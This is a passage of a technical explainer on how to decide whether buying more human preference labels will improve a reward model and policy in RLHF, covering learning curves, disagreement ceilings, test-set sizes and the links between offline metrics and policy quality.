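# The marginal value of additional human preference labels in alignment training

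## Preference labels and the decision to buy more

The marginal value of additional human preference labels is the worth of the improvement another batch would bring to a language model, given the labels its developer already has. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers use these labels in alignment training to fit a model's behavior to what people want. Much of what people want, such as the right tone or a sensible length, is hard to write down as a rule, but most people can pick the better of two answers when they see both.

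Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference training as one of three parts of "post-training", which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward for answers whose correctness a program can check. Preference training covers the qualities that no program can check, and its human labels are expensive. Lambert reports that a smaller contract with a labeling company runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000. A developer who has already paid for one contract has to consider how much a second would add.

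### From one judgment to a changed model

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a lease. The model writes response A, which has two sentences, and response B, which has nine. A labeler reads both and picks A. That choice is one preference label, also called a comparison.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method for training a model on such choices that Lambert's textbook still treats as standard. The OpenAI team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. Its models then wrote several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors, about 40 people, ranked four to nine responses at once to save time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, but these overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the comparisons into the training data as if they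 were independent, a single pass over the data caused overfitting. The number of labels therefore means little without the number of prompts they came from.

The comparisons train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of rankings, turns two scores into a probability:

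P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.5. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, however many are collected. A higher average score therefore does not indicate a better reward model.

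Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

In the lease example, A scores one point higher than B, so the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B. The label's push on the two scores equals one minus the probability that the reward model gave the labeler's choice, so the push is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. A label that the model already predicts with near certainty barely changes it. Later labels tend to add less than earlier ones partly because the model already predicts more of them.

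The policy, which is the language model that writes the responses, changes only in the next step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm and about 31,000 prompts for which they had no human labels. The labeler who preferred the short lease summary never sees the new responses, so that preference affects their scores only through what the reward model has generalized from it.

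That makes it risky to let the policy wander, so developers subtract a penalty and maximize

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting one. It is zero if nothing has changed. A value of 5 means that the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 150 times more likely than they were at the start. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large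 Language Models Part I* (2023) similarly explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses used to train the reward model.

The size of the penalty needed seems to vary a good deal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than a tenth of a point off the score, and the paper acknowledges that it may have been unnecessary. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, but found that runs with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models did better at 0.0325. The paper connects this with earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to overoptimize, meaning to push the score up until true quality stalls or falls. These reward models were better because they were larger, but if the same holds for reward models that improve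 through more labels, extra labels could both make scores more accurate and leave room to optimize further.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result that the policy maximizing the penalized objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the loss on the comparisons can train the policy directly. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy's implied scores rank wrongly.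 DPO uses the same kind of labels as reward-model training and leaves the question of how many to buy unchanged.

### Learning curve, error floor and marginal value

A learning curve shows how performance changes with the number of training labels. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, define its value at each size as a training method's average error on new data, taken over all training sets of that size and over the randomness of training. Developers can't observe this average, so they estimate it at a few sizes, with noise in each estimate. The definition also assumes that every label is drawn at random from the same source, so a batch chosen for its difficulty lies on a different curve.

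Most learning curves fall steeply and then flatten, though Mohr and van Rijn note exceptions, especially in deep learning, where error sometimes rises before it falls again. The curve flattens toward the error floor, which is the error that would remain with unlimited labels of the same kind. The floor depends partly on the model, and a more capable reward model may reach a lower one with the same labels. Disagreement between labelers also raises the floor, because no reward model can predict a choice that depends on who makes it. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons.

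That agreement rate allows a rough estimate of the lowest error rate a reward model could reach. If every pair were equally contentious, about 84% of labelers would side with the majority on each (0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73), and a perfect reward model would still be wrong 16% of the time. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, a perfect model would be wrong about 27% of the time. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested were wrong 27.6% of the time. So, if both figures come from similar pairs, those models were either close to the lowest possible error rate or some eleven points above it. More labels would be nearly worthless in the first case but might be worth a great deal in the second. The slope of the learning curve could distinguish the two cases.

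The slope also distinguishes the average gain per label so far from the gain on the next batch, which are easy to confuse when discussing a budget. A reward model that guesses at random is right half the time, so accuracy of 72.4% is a gain of 22.4 points, or somewhat under one point per thousand prompts over the roughly 33,000 prompts in the dataset. Another 33,000 prompts at that rate would raise accuracy to about 95%, far above what is possible when labelers disagree this often. The average includes the early gains, which were larger per label and which the developer cannot buy again. Marginal value is the gain from the next batch alone, and it can be very small even when the average gain is large.

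### The decision in words

A developer should buy a batch of labels if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost of the labels and the training and evaluation they require, and more than the best other use of the money.

The cost of buying more labels should include training and evaluation, because new labels don't improve the model until someone retrains the reward model and reruns the policy optimization, and the result then has to be tested. Mohr and van Rijn express the same idea with a utility curve, which combines the learning curve with the costs of acquiring data and training on it. They call the point where further data would lower utility the utility-based stopping point. It can come well before the learning curve flattens, so rising accuracy alone doesn't justify buying more labels.

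The money could instead go to labels from AI systems, which have changed the comparison considerably. Lambert reports that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data in academic studies, while the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Public evidence does not settle whether the studies or the laboratories are right, because as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

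Timing also complicates the decision. Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, developers throw out a larger share of the early ones for poor quality, and a team hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Some teams never see an improvement but keep collecting labels on responses from models they have little confidence in, because the contract is still running. Waiting to buy has drawbacks too, because vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead and comparisons appear to work best when they are on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current version of the policy or a close relative. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of the business. That may be right, but one would also expect this much unused data if many developers bought labels without forecasting how much they would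 help.

### Three quantities to keep apart

A more accurate reward model, a better policy, and an improvement that is worth something are three different results. Reports of progress often present one as another, which is an easy mistake because the figures can look similar. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, the reward models predicted the labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, and 73.4% of the time labelers preferred the finished model, InstructGPT, to a version that had learned only from written answers. The two percentages are close by coincidence, since the first is a scoring model's accuracy on pairs of responses and the second is a win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer one policy's response to another's.

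Even for the reward model alone, whether more data helps depends on the test. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million preference pairs from public forum votes. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers but showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preference.

A reward model that scores better, whatever the test, need not produce a better policy. The improvement may be on response pairs unlike anything the policy writes, or the optimization may go too far. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) cites the finding that true reward first rises and then falls as optimization proceeds, and it judges a reward model by the performance of the policy trained from it. A policy can also improve without new labels, because someone lowered β or chose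 better prompts. Attributing an improvement to new labels therefore requires keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed.

A win rate does not measure how much an improvement is worth, which depends on how the model is used. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For a company that pays for every response it serves, much of the value of that result lies in the hundredfold difference in size. Both written answers and comparisons contributed to the result. A win rate can also overstate an improvement's worth. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, who were not the customers writing the prompts.

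A developer who wants an estimate before signing a contract can take the steps in this order:

1. Choose the measure of improvement, and decide how large a change would matter.
2. Train on growing portions of the labels already in hand and plot the learning curve.
3. Extend the curve to the size that the new batch would give, with a range around the forecast, and check it against what others have found at similar sizes.
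4. Translate the forecast for the reward model into a forecast for the policy.
5. Work out which prompts and responses the new labels should cover, since this may change the forecast.
6. Price the batch, including the retraining and testing, and price the alternatives.
7. Buy, buy less, or spend the money elsewhere. If the answer is to buy, the first usable delivery adds a point to the curve, and the developer can revise the forecast before committing to the next contract.

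## Choosing the measure of improvement

The measure plotted on a learning curve can determine whether more labels look worthwhile. Five measures are in common use. Developers can record the reward model's log loss or its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are labels kept out of training. They can also use a public benchmark, or best-of-N, which means sampling N responses to each prompt and grading the one the reward model scores highest. The fifth measure, the trained policy's win rate with human judges, is the most direct but also the slowest and most expensive to obtain.

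| Measure | Cost of each point on the curve | Noise (95% interval) | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log loss | Minutes of computing, once the test labels exist | Varies with the confidence of the scores | Whether errors matter to the policy |
| Held-out accuracy | The same | ±2 points with 2,000 comparisons | How far apart the scores are |
| Public benchmark | Minutes of computing | ±3 points on a domain of 450 prompts, ±8 on one of 160 | The developer's own prompts and policy |
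| Best-of-N quality | N responses per prompt, plus grading | ±4 points with 500 prompts | How much of the gain survives training |
| Human win rate | A policy training run, plus judging | ±2 points with 2,000 judgments | Rare failures, and the reason for any gain |

These intervals cover only the luck of which prompts end up in the test, at typical scores. Retraining adds noise of its own.

### Accuracy, log loss and noisy labels

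Held-out accuracy is the share of test comparisons on which the reward model gives the labeler's choice the higher score. Held-out log loss is the quantity that training minimizes, averaged over the test comparisons. One can change without the other. Suppose a reward model scores the two-sentence lease summary 0.1 points above the nine-sentence one, and the gap widens to a full point after training on more labels. Accuracy doesn't change, because the ranking was already correct, but the loss on that comparison falls from 0.64 to 0.31.

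*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on each, starting from four language models. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept at least 88% of its best accuracy, though its predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. The paper concludes that preference datasets are extremely tolerant of noise. That seems too generous for deciding whether to buy more labels. If a reward model is right 70% of the time, keeping 93% of that accuracy means being right 65% of the time, and a five-point loss is large for a developer considering paying for a one-point gain.

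Log loss would reflect the lost confidence, but it is also sensitive to overconfidence. In the same experiments, calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on one dataset when 30% of the labels were wrong. The reward model trained on cleaner labels had been overconfident. A developer can correct much of this overconfidence by dividing every score by one constant, chosen on separate comparisons, before computing the loss. The rankings stay the same, and the curve then mostly reflects what the reward model has learned about preferences.

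### The ceiling set by disagreement

Ouyang and colleagues' agreement rate of about 73% put the ceiling on accuracy at 73–84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. For any other project, if two labelers give the same answer on a share *a* of pairs, the ceiling lies between *a* and

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 76% for an earlier summarization project, which gives an accuracy ceiling of 76–86%. Labeler disagreement also sets a floor on log loss. If 84% of labelers side with the majority on every pair, no reward model can average a log loss below 0.44. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.69.

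Published rates of agreement between labelers are a poor substitute for measuring it on the developer's own data, because agreement depends on the prompts, the instructions and how similar the responses are. Having a second labeler judge 500 of the test pairs gives the agreement rate to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether a reward model with 72% accuracy has obvious room to improve.

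A developer could raise the ceiling by collecting three labels for every test pair and scoring against the majority. With 84% of labelers on the majority side, the ceiling rises from 84% to 93%. But to detect a gain, the money is better spent on labeling new pairs. If a reward model's agreement with the majority view improves by one point, its accuracy improves by 0.68 points against single labels and by 0.86 points against the majority of three. The larger improvement reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of only 1.6, while the number of labels per pair triples.

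### How many test comparisons a one-point gain needs

A reward model might be right 70% of the time, and a successor trained on more labels 71% of the time. By convention, a test should have a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that it reports a difference only one time in twenty when there is none and detects a real one-point gain four times in five. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the gain must equal their sum, 2.80 standard errors. The square of 2.80 is about 7.85.

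If each reward model has its own test set of n comparisons, the variance of the difference is (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 0.29) / n, or 0.416 / n. Setting the one-point gain equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

n = 7.85 × 0.416 / 0.01² ≈ 33,000 comparisons per model

That would be 66,000 test comparisons in all, a large bill for checking one point of accuracy.

It is much cheaper to give both reward models the same test set. Most comparisons are then either easy for both or hard for both, and these cancel out. Only the comparisons that one model gets right and the other gets wrong carry information about the difference. Suppose these make up 10% of the set, with the successor alone right on 5.5% and the original alone right on 4.5%. The variance of the difference is then about 0.10 / n, so

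n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800 comparisons

The 10% is an assumption, and a developer can replace it with a count from two reward models already trained. At 5% the test needs about 3,900 comparisons, and at 20% about 15,700. At 10%, a test with 2,000 comparisons can reliably detect only gains of at least two points, which may be more than the whole batch would produce.

Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent. Comparisons taken from a single ranking overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A different random seed can also shift a reward model's accuracy. Enlarging the test set doesn't remove that variation, so the developer has to train more than once at each training set size.

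### Benchmarks, best-of-N and win rates

Public benchmarks are cheap because someone else has already paid for the labels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, math and safety. In most domains the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Testing a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the paper raises the possibility that public models had been tuned to the older test.

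A benchmark's prompts differ from the developer's, which is a more serious problem for estimating marginal value. Shen and colleagues found that larger training sets improved accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but often left the RewardBench score unchanged and sometimes lowered it. WorldPM's results were similarly uneven across types of test. A flat curve on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that more labels would not help in the developer's own product.

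Best-of-N is closer to real use because the reward model chooses among responses that the current policy generated. Where answers are checkable, as in math and code, a program can grade them. Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, and *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship on code and math with a different benchmark.

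The prompts have to be hard enough, though. Malik and colleagues sampled from a fairly weak 8-billion-parameter model because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice among them hardly mattered. A developer with a strong current policy will have the same problem on easy tasks.

Best-of-N also tends to overstate the gains from training. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) used the same reward models to select among samples and to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and the gains from training were considerably smaller. In one configuration, PPO raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. Training has to make the policy write, on its first attempt, the kind of good response that selection only has to recognize among existing samples.

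Human win rates avoid these gaps but take many judgments to measure precisely. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days, about 2,000 per model. The 95% intervals were still about ±10 points on the site's rating scale. Only 44 points separated the best policy from the worst, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56% for the best against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model, but the differences were within the noise. At the significance and power used above, distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even 50% takes about 4,900 judgments. Each further point on the learning curve requires training another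 policy and collecting another round of judgments.

### Whether offline scores predict a better policy

Few developers can do that for every point, so they have to rely on offline scores, which need no policy training. A long-standing concern is that these scores may not predict policy performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether anyone had validated accuracy on a fixed dataset as a predictor of performance.

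The Chatbot Arena experiment gave the most encouraging result. Accuracy on 16,038 human comparisons from the site was the best single predictor of the nine policies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings. But with only nine reward models, a rough 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics across many domains, so luck probably contributed to this metric's top rank.

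*RewardBench 2* tested 17 reward models with PPO, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Three deliberately bad reward models produced policies that scored between 38.0 and 56.4, so a very low benchmark score was a useful warning. Among nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, however, higher scores did not predict better policies. Their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the correlation was slightly negative. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may have hidden some differences. If the same plateau holds for reward models that differ only in how many labels they were trained on, a developer could pay for labels that make the reward model much more accurate but barely improve the policy.

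The most accurate reward models in that experiment produced even weaker policies. Three of them were built on a different language model from the policy's own family. They scored 69 to 73 on the benchmark and had the best results in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between reward model and policy. They found a smaller loss when the training prompts did not match.

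Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation for some of these failures. PPO is a policy gradient algorithm, so it makes a response more likely if its score is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score therefore changes the policy very little at each step. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the spread of scores over responses that the policy is likely to write, after putting different reward models on a common scale. The paper proves that the time needed to raise true quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

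To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models. A gold reward model, meaning one that stands in for human judges, supplied the true quality. Five of the six reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from elsewhere. For the sixth, the team squeezed the gold model's scores together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had little variance. After one pass over the prompts, the correlations with the gain in true quality were:

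- 0.83 for reward variance;
- −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses;
- 0.94 for the average of variance and overall accuracy.

The negative figure should not be taken as a general result, because the team built one of the six reward models to make accuracy fail as a measure. Among the five ordinary models, variance rose with accuracy on the policy's own responses, while accuracy on other responses mostly fell. The model trained entirely on the policy's responses was the most accurate on those, at 66%, and the least accurate on the others, at 63%.

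Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran a broader test with four language models and 13 reward models, again using a gold reward model as the judge. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though the test examples came from the same prompts as the policy training. They argue that many ranking errors do no harm. If a reward model wrongly ranks a worse response above a better one but still scores it below the policy's average, training does not push the policy toward it. Excluding such errors usually raised the correlation, but not above 0.4.

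Part of the conflict with the Chatbot Arena result may come from the training method. In that experiment, the reward models only picked which responses DPO would treat as chosen and rejected, so the distance between scores had no effect on the policy, as it would have with policy gradient training. Accuracy is therefore a more defensible measure for developers who use a reward model to select DPO pairs than for those who use PPO. Log loss does respond to the distance between scores, but the case for it as a predictor is mostly theoretical because these studies focused on accuracy.

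None of the four studies varied only the number of labels. They compared reward models with different origins, data or training settings, and the policies had at most 8 billion parameters. Accuracy could plausibly predict better when only the label count changes, but a developer would have to check this.

### Rare failures need their own curves

An average over all prompts can improve while the reward model gets worse at judging dangerous responses. Suppose 2% of test comparisons involve a response that would cause serious harm, and accuracy on these falls from 90% to 60%. The overall average drops by 0.6 points, which even the 7,800-comparison test would probably not detect. If accuracy on the other 98% rose by one point, the overall average would rise.

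In a milder case from *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on three successive versions of the same language model had very similar average scores, but accuracy on the safety domain was 89.8% for the earliest version and about 86% for the later two. With only 450 safety prompts, that gap is hard to distinguish from noise.

A random sample of ordinary prompts would contain too few safety cases to measure improvement on them. Detecting a five-point change takes a little over 300 safety comparisons if two reward models differ in correctness on 10% of them. If safety cases make up 2% of ordinary comparisons, the developer would have to label more than 15,000 to find that many. It makes more sense to collect safety comparisons deliberately and plot a separate curve for each kind of failure that matters. Frick and colleagues give some further support for tracking weak areas. Their correlation rose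 from 0.77 to 0.80 when they emphasized each reward model's weakest categories, and they suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The increase is too small to prove this with nine models.

Safety accuracy also combines errors with very different consequences. By Shang and colleagues' reasoning, the errors to count are harmful responses that score above the policy's average, because training will make those more common. Even a low count does not give the policy's failure rate, which has to be measured by sampling from the policy itself. If a developer checks 3,000 sampled responses and finds none harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A product that serves millions of responses a day could still produce thousands of harmful ones daily.

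### A rule for choosing

The developer should choose the measure before plotting any results. With five measures and several domains to choose from, at least one curve will probably appear to show improvement by chance.

The rule is to use the cheapest measure that covers the prompts and responses the policy will actually produce and can detect the smallest gain that would change the decision to buy. For most developers this will be log loss on held-out comparisons between the current policy's own responses, with accuracy alongside it because accuracy is easier to interpret. Applying the rule takes some preparation:

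1. Write down the smallest gain that would justify another batch, and calculate how many test comparisons it takes to detect that gain.
2. Draw the test prompts from real use, and give every reward model on the curve the same test set.
3. Have a second labeler judge some of the pairs, to estimate the ceiling.
4. Set aside a separate test set for each serious kind of failure, and decide how large a decline would rule out a purchase whatever the average does.
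5. If the policy will train with PPO or a similar algorithm, record the reward variance on its responses as well.
6. Run best-of-N at the smallest and largest training sizes. If log loss improves between them and best-of-N quality does not, the log-loss curve is not a safe basis for forecasting the policy.

The developer can then put off measuring human win rates until there are two trained policies worth comparing. If the affordable test set is too small to detect the gain from step 1, the developer should buy more test comparisons before more training labels.

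## Measuring a learning curve on the labels already held

A developer who holds 64,000 preference labels can estimate what the last 32,000 were worth by training a second reward model without them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a guide to training models on example answers, recommends a similar test: train on the full dataset and on half of it, and take the gap in quality as a loose estimate of the gain from doubling. But two points can't show whether the gains are shrinking, and the gap between them may be mostly noise. A fuller curve takes more training runs:

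1. Set aside the test comparisons by prompt, so that no test prompt appears in the training labels. Set aside a smaller validation set in the same way, for tuning.
2. Put the remaining prompts in random order. Take labels from the top of the list until there are 4,000, then continue to 8,000, 16,000 and so on. Each subset then contains all the smaller ones.
3. Train a reward model on each subset, always starting from the same language model. At each size, try several learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and several numbers of passes over the data, and keep the combination that does best on the validation set.
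4. Score every reward model on the same test set, overall and by domain.
5. Repeat with a new random order and a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.
6. Record the mean and the spread at each size.

Doubling the subset size limits the extra training, because the four subsets below 64,000 contain only 60,000 labels in total. It also spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic axis. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) recommends considering such an axis because a linear one can hide small but real gains.

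### An invented example

Suppose the developer follows these steps and gets the averages below. All the figures are invented. Held-out error is 100% minus held-out accuracy.

| Training labels | Held-out error | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per thousand added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 36.0% | – | – |
| 8,000 | 34.1% | 1.9 points | 0.48 points |
| 16,000 | 32.6% | 1.5 points | 0.19 points |
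| 32,000 | 31.4% | 1.2 points | 0.075 points |
| 64,000 | 30.4% | 1.0 point | 0.031 points |

The gain per doubling falls by about half across the table, while the gain per thousand labels falls by a factor of 15. The second figure matters more when buying labels, because vendors charge by the label. OpenAI's half-and-full test would predict another full point at 128,000 labels. That looks slightly optimistic, since each doubling so far has brought a smaller gain than the one before. Estimating how much smaller the next gain will be requires fitting a curve to the table.

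Mohr and van Rijn define a cutoff as the smallest training size at which multiplying the data by some factor improves performance by less than a chosen amount. If the factor is two and the amount is one point, the developer is at the cutoff.

Noise makes this hard to judge. Suppose each average has a 95% interval of half a point either way. If the errors are independent, the interval on the difference between two averages is about 0.7 points either way, so the last doubling brought somewhere between 0.3 and 1.7 points. A one-point improvement therefore took between about 19,000 and 110,000 labels. The developer also can't tell whether the last doubling really brought less than the one before it.

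Plots often show one standard error instead of a 95% interval. If the half-point bar is one standard error, the 95% interval for the last gain runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points, and the curve might already be flat.

Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone releasing a preference dataset should report how much training on the full set improves results over training on 10–25% of it. The gain is easier to measure when the two sizes are this far apart. In the example, going from 16,000 to 64,000 labels adds 2.2 points, well outside the noise, but that gain covers two doublings, so the average per doubling overstates the gain from the more recent one.

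### How many runs each point needs

Training only once at each dataset size can produce a learning curve with the wrong shape. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, trained policies on rankings of three responses per prompt and scored the policies with a public reward model. A 7-billion-parameter policy, trained with one seed, scored 54.7 with 1,500 prompts, 53.0 with 2,000 and 56.1 with 3,000. It seems unlikely that adding 500 prompts made the policy worse and adding another 1,000 then improved it so much. A smaller policy, trained with three seeds, improved steadily at the same sizes, scoring 49.6, 50.8 and 53.3.

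*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the noise in reward models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained 30 times at each of ten training-set sizes on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 1.1 to 2.2 points, so even with 30 runs, the 95% intervals for mean accuracy were ±0.4 to ±0.8 points. Some of this noise was avoidable, because each run drew a new test set of up to 2,000 comparisons, which alone gives a standard deviation of about one point. Using the same test set for every run removes most of that noise from the differences between sizes, and using nested training subsets removes a little more because neighboring sizes share half their labels.

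If the remaining standard deviation is one point, an interval of plus or minus half a point takes about 16 runs at each training-set size. If the standard deviation is half a point, four runs per size are enough. The developer can estimate it from a few runs at 8,000 labels, which take little compute, though it may shrink as the training set grows.

The spread at the largest size can understate the noise, because every run there uses the same 64,000 labels and only the seed varies. A different 64,000 labels from the same source might have given a different result. Two random halves of the dataset, drawn independently, also share about half their labels. Splitting the dataset into two halves with no prompts in common gives a better estimate of the noise at 32,000, and the developer can assume that the noise at 64,000 is somewhat smaller.

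Repeated runs are needed even when a curve fits the points closely. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits six coefficients to 16 combinations of model size and training method. It warns that the close fit does not establish a general law, partly because the analysis includes no variation between seeds.

### Errors that change the slope

When the training and test sets share prompts, a reward model looks better than it is. The learning curve is also too steep, which is a worse problem when deciding whether to buy more labels. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, about two per prompt, and Kaufmann and colleagues split it by comparison rather than by prompt. If every prompt had exactly two comparisons, about 80% of the test comparisons would share a prompt with the full training set, but only 8% would share one with the smallest subset. Any benefit from having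 seen the prompt would then grow with the training set and look like a benefit of more labels. The effect on their results was probably small, since their best curve was flat over its second half, where the overlap was still growing.

In the worst case, overlap between training and test data can account for most of a result. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to pick the response a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy, with test examples derived from the training pairs. After Kirin split the data by pair and made some smaller corrections, accuracy was 61.5%. This is a single-author preprint about small probes, and sharing whole pairs is a more serious leak than sharing prompts. Still, checking for shared prompts takes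 little effort, and the check should cover reworded copies as well as exact ones.

Kirin also found that the order of the responses can bias any judge that reads both at once. One evaluator scored 94.9% when the preferred response always came first and 19.2% when it came second. A reward model that scores each response separately can't have this problem, but other reward models need testing with the responses in both orders.

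Using the same training settings at every dataset size can flatten a learning curve that should rise. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained with three passes over the data, accuracy was 71.0% with a tenth of the training set, or about 580 comparisons, and 70.9% with all of it. With two passes, it rose from 71.8% to 74.2%. A developer who had settled on three passes would have concluded that labels beyond the first few hundred did not improve accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the third pass overfits to patterns in the training data. Viering and Loog warn more generally that the best settings can depend strongly on the size of the training set, so tuning them only once gives a suboptimal curve.

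The best setting also depends on the measure. On RewardBench 2, three passes beat two at every size, and the score rose from 33.2 to 52.6 in the same runs whose MultiPref results looked flat. The developer should therefore tune on the validation set, using the measure that the curve will plot. Choosing settings on the test set would favor whichever size got the most attempts.

A learning curve that adds the oldest labels first replays how the dataset grew, but it mixes the effect of quantity with changes in how the labels were produced. Over a long project, labelers gain experience, instructions change and newer policies generate the responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a labeling effort of about nine months, shows how much the source of the labels can matter. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set brought almost no gain, while adding curated pairs improved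 performance steadily. A developer who plotted both on one axis could get a plateau or a climb depending on which pairs came first.

Random order avoids this, but the resulting curve estimates the value of adding labels like the average one already held, and the next batch will probably resemble the most recent labels. To check whether this matters, the developer can train one reward model on early labels and another on an equal number of recent labels, then test both on recent comparisons. If the model trained on recent labels does clearly better, the main curve probably understates the value of the next batch.

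Kaufmann and colleagues built their subsets by adding all of one labeler's comparisons at a time, because one of their methods needed many comparisons from each person. Their larger subsets therefore contain more people as well as more labels. This makes the resulting learning curve more useful to a developer planning to hire new labelers than to one extending a contract with the same team.

Accuracy can also level off at different dataset sizes in different domains. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on one general dataset needed only 10–25% of it to reach 95% of their final accuracy, while those trained on a safety dataset needed at least half. In a mixture of the two, the overall curve could look nearly flat while safety was still improving. Scoring each domain separately would show this without extra training.

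### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

A developer can halve a dataset with four comparisons on each of 10,000 prompts by dropping half the prompts or by dropping two comparisons from every prompt. Both methods leave 20,000 labels, but the resulting reward models may differ considerably.

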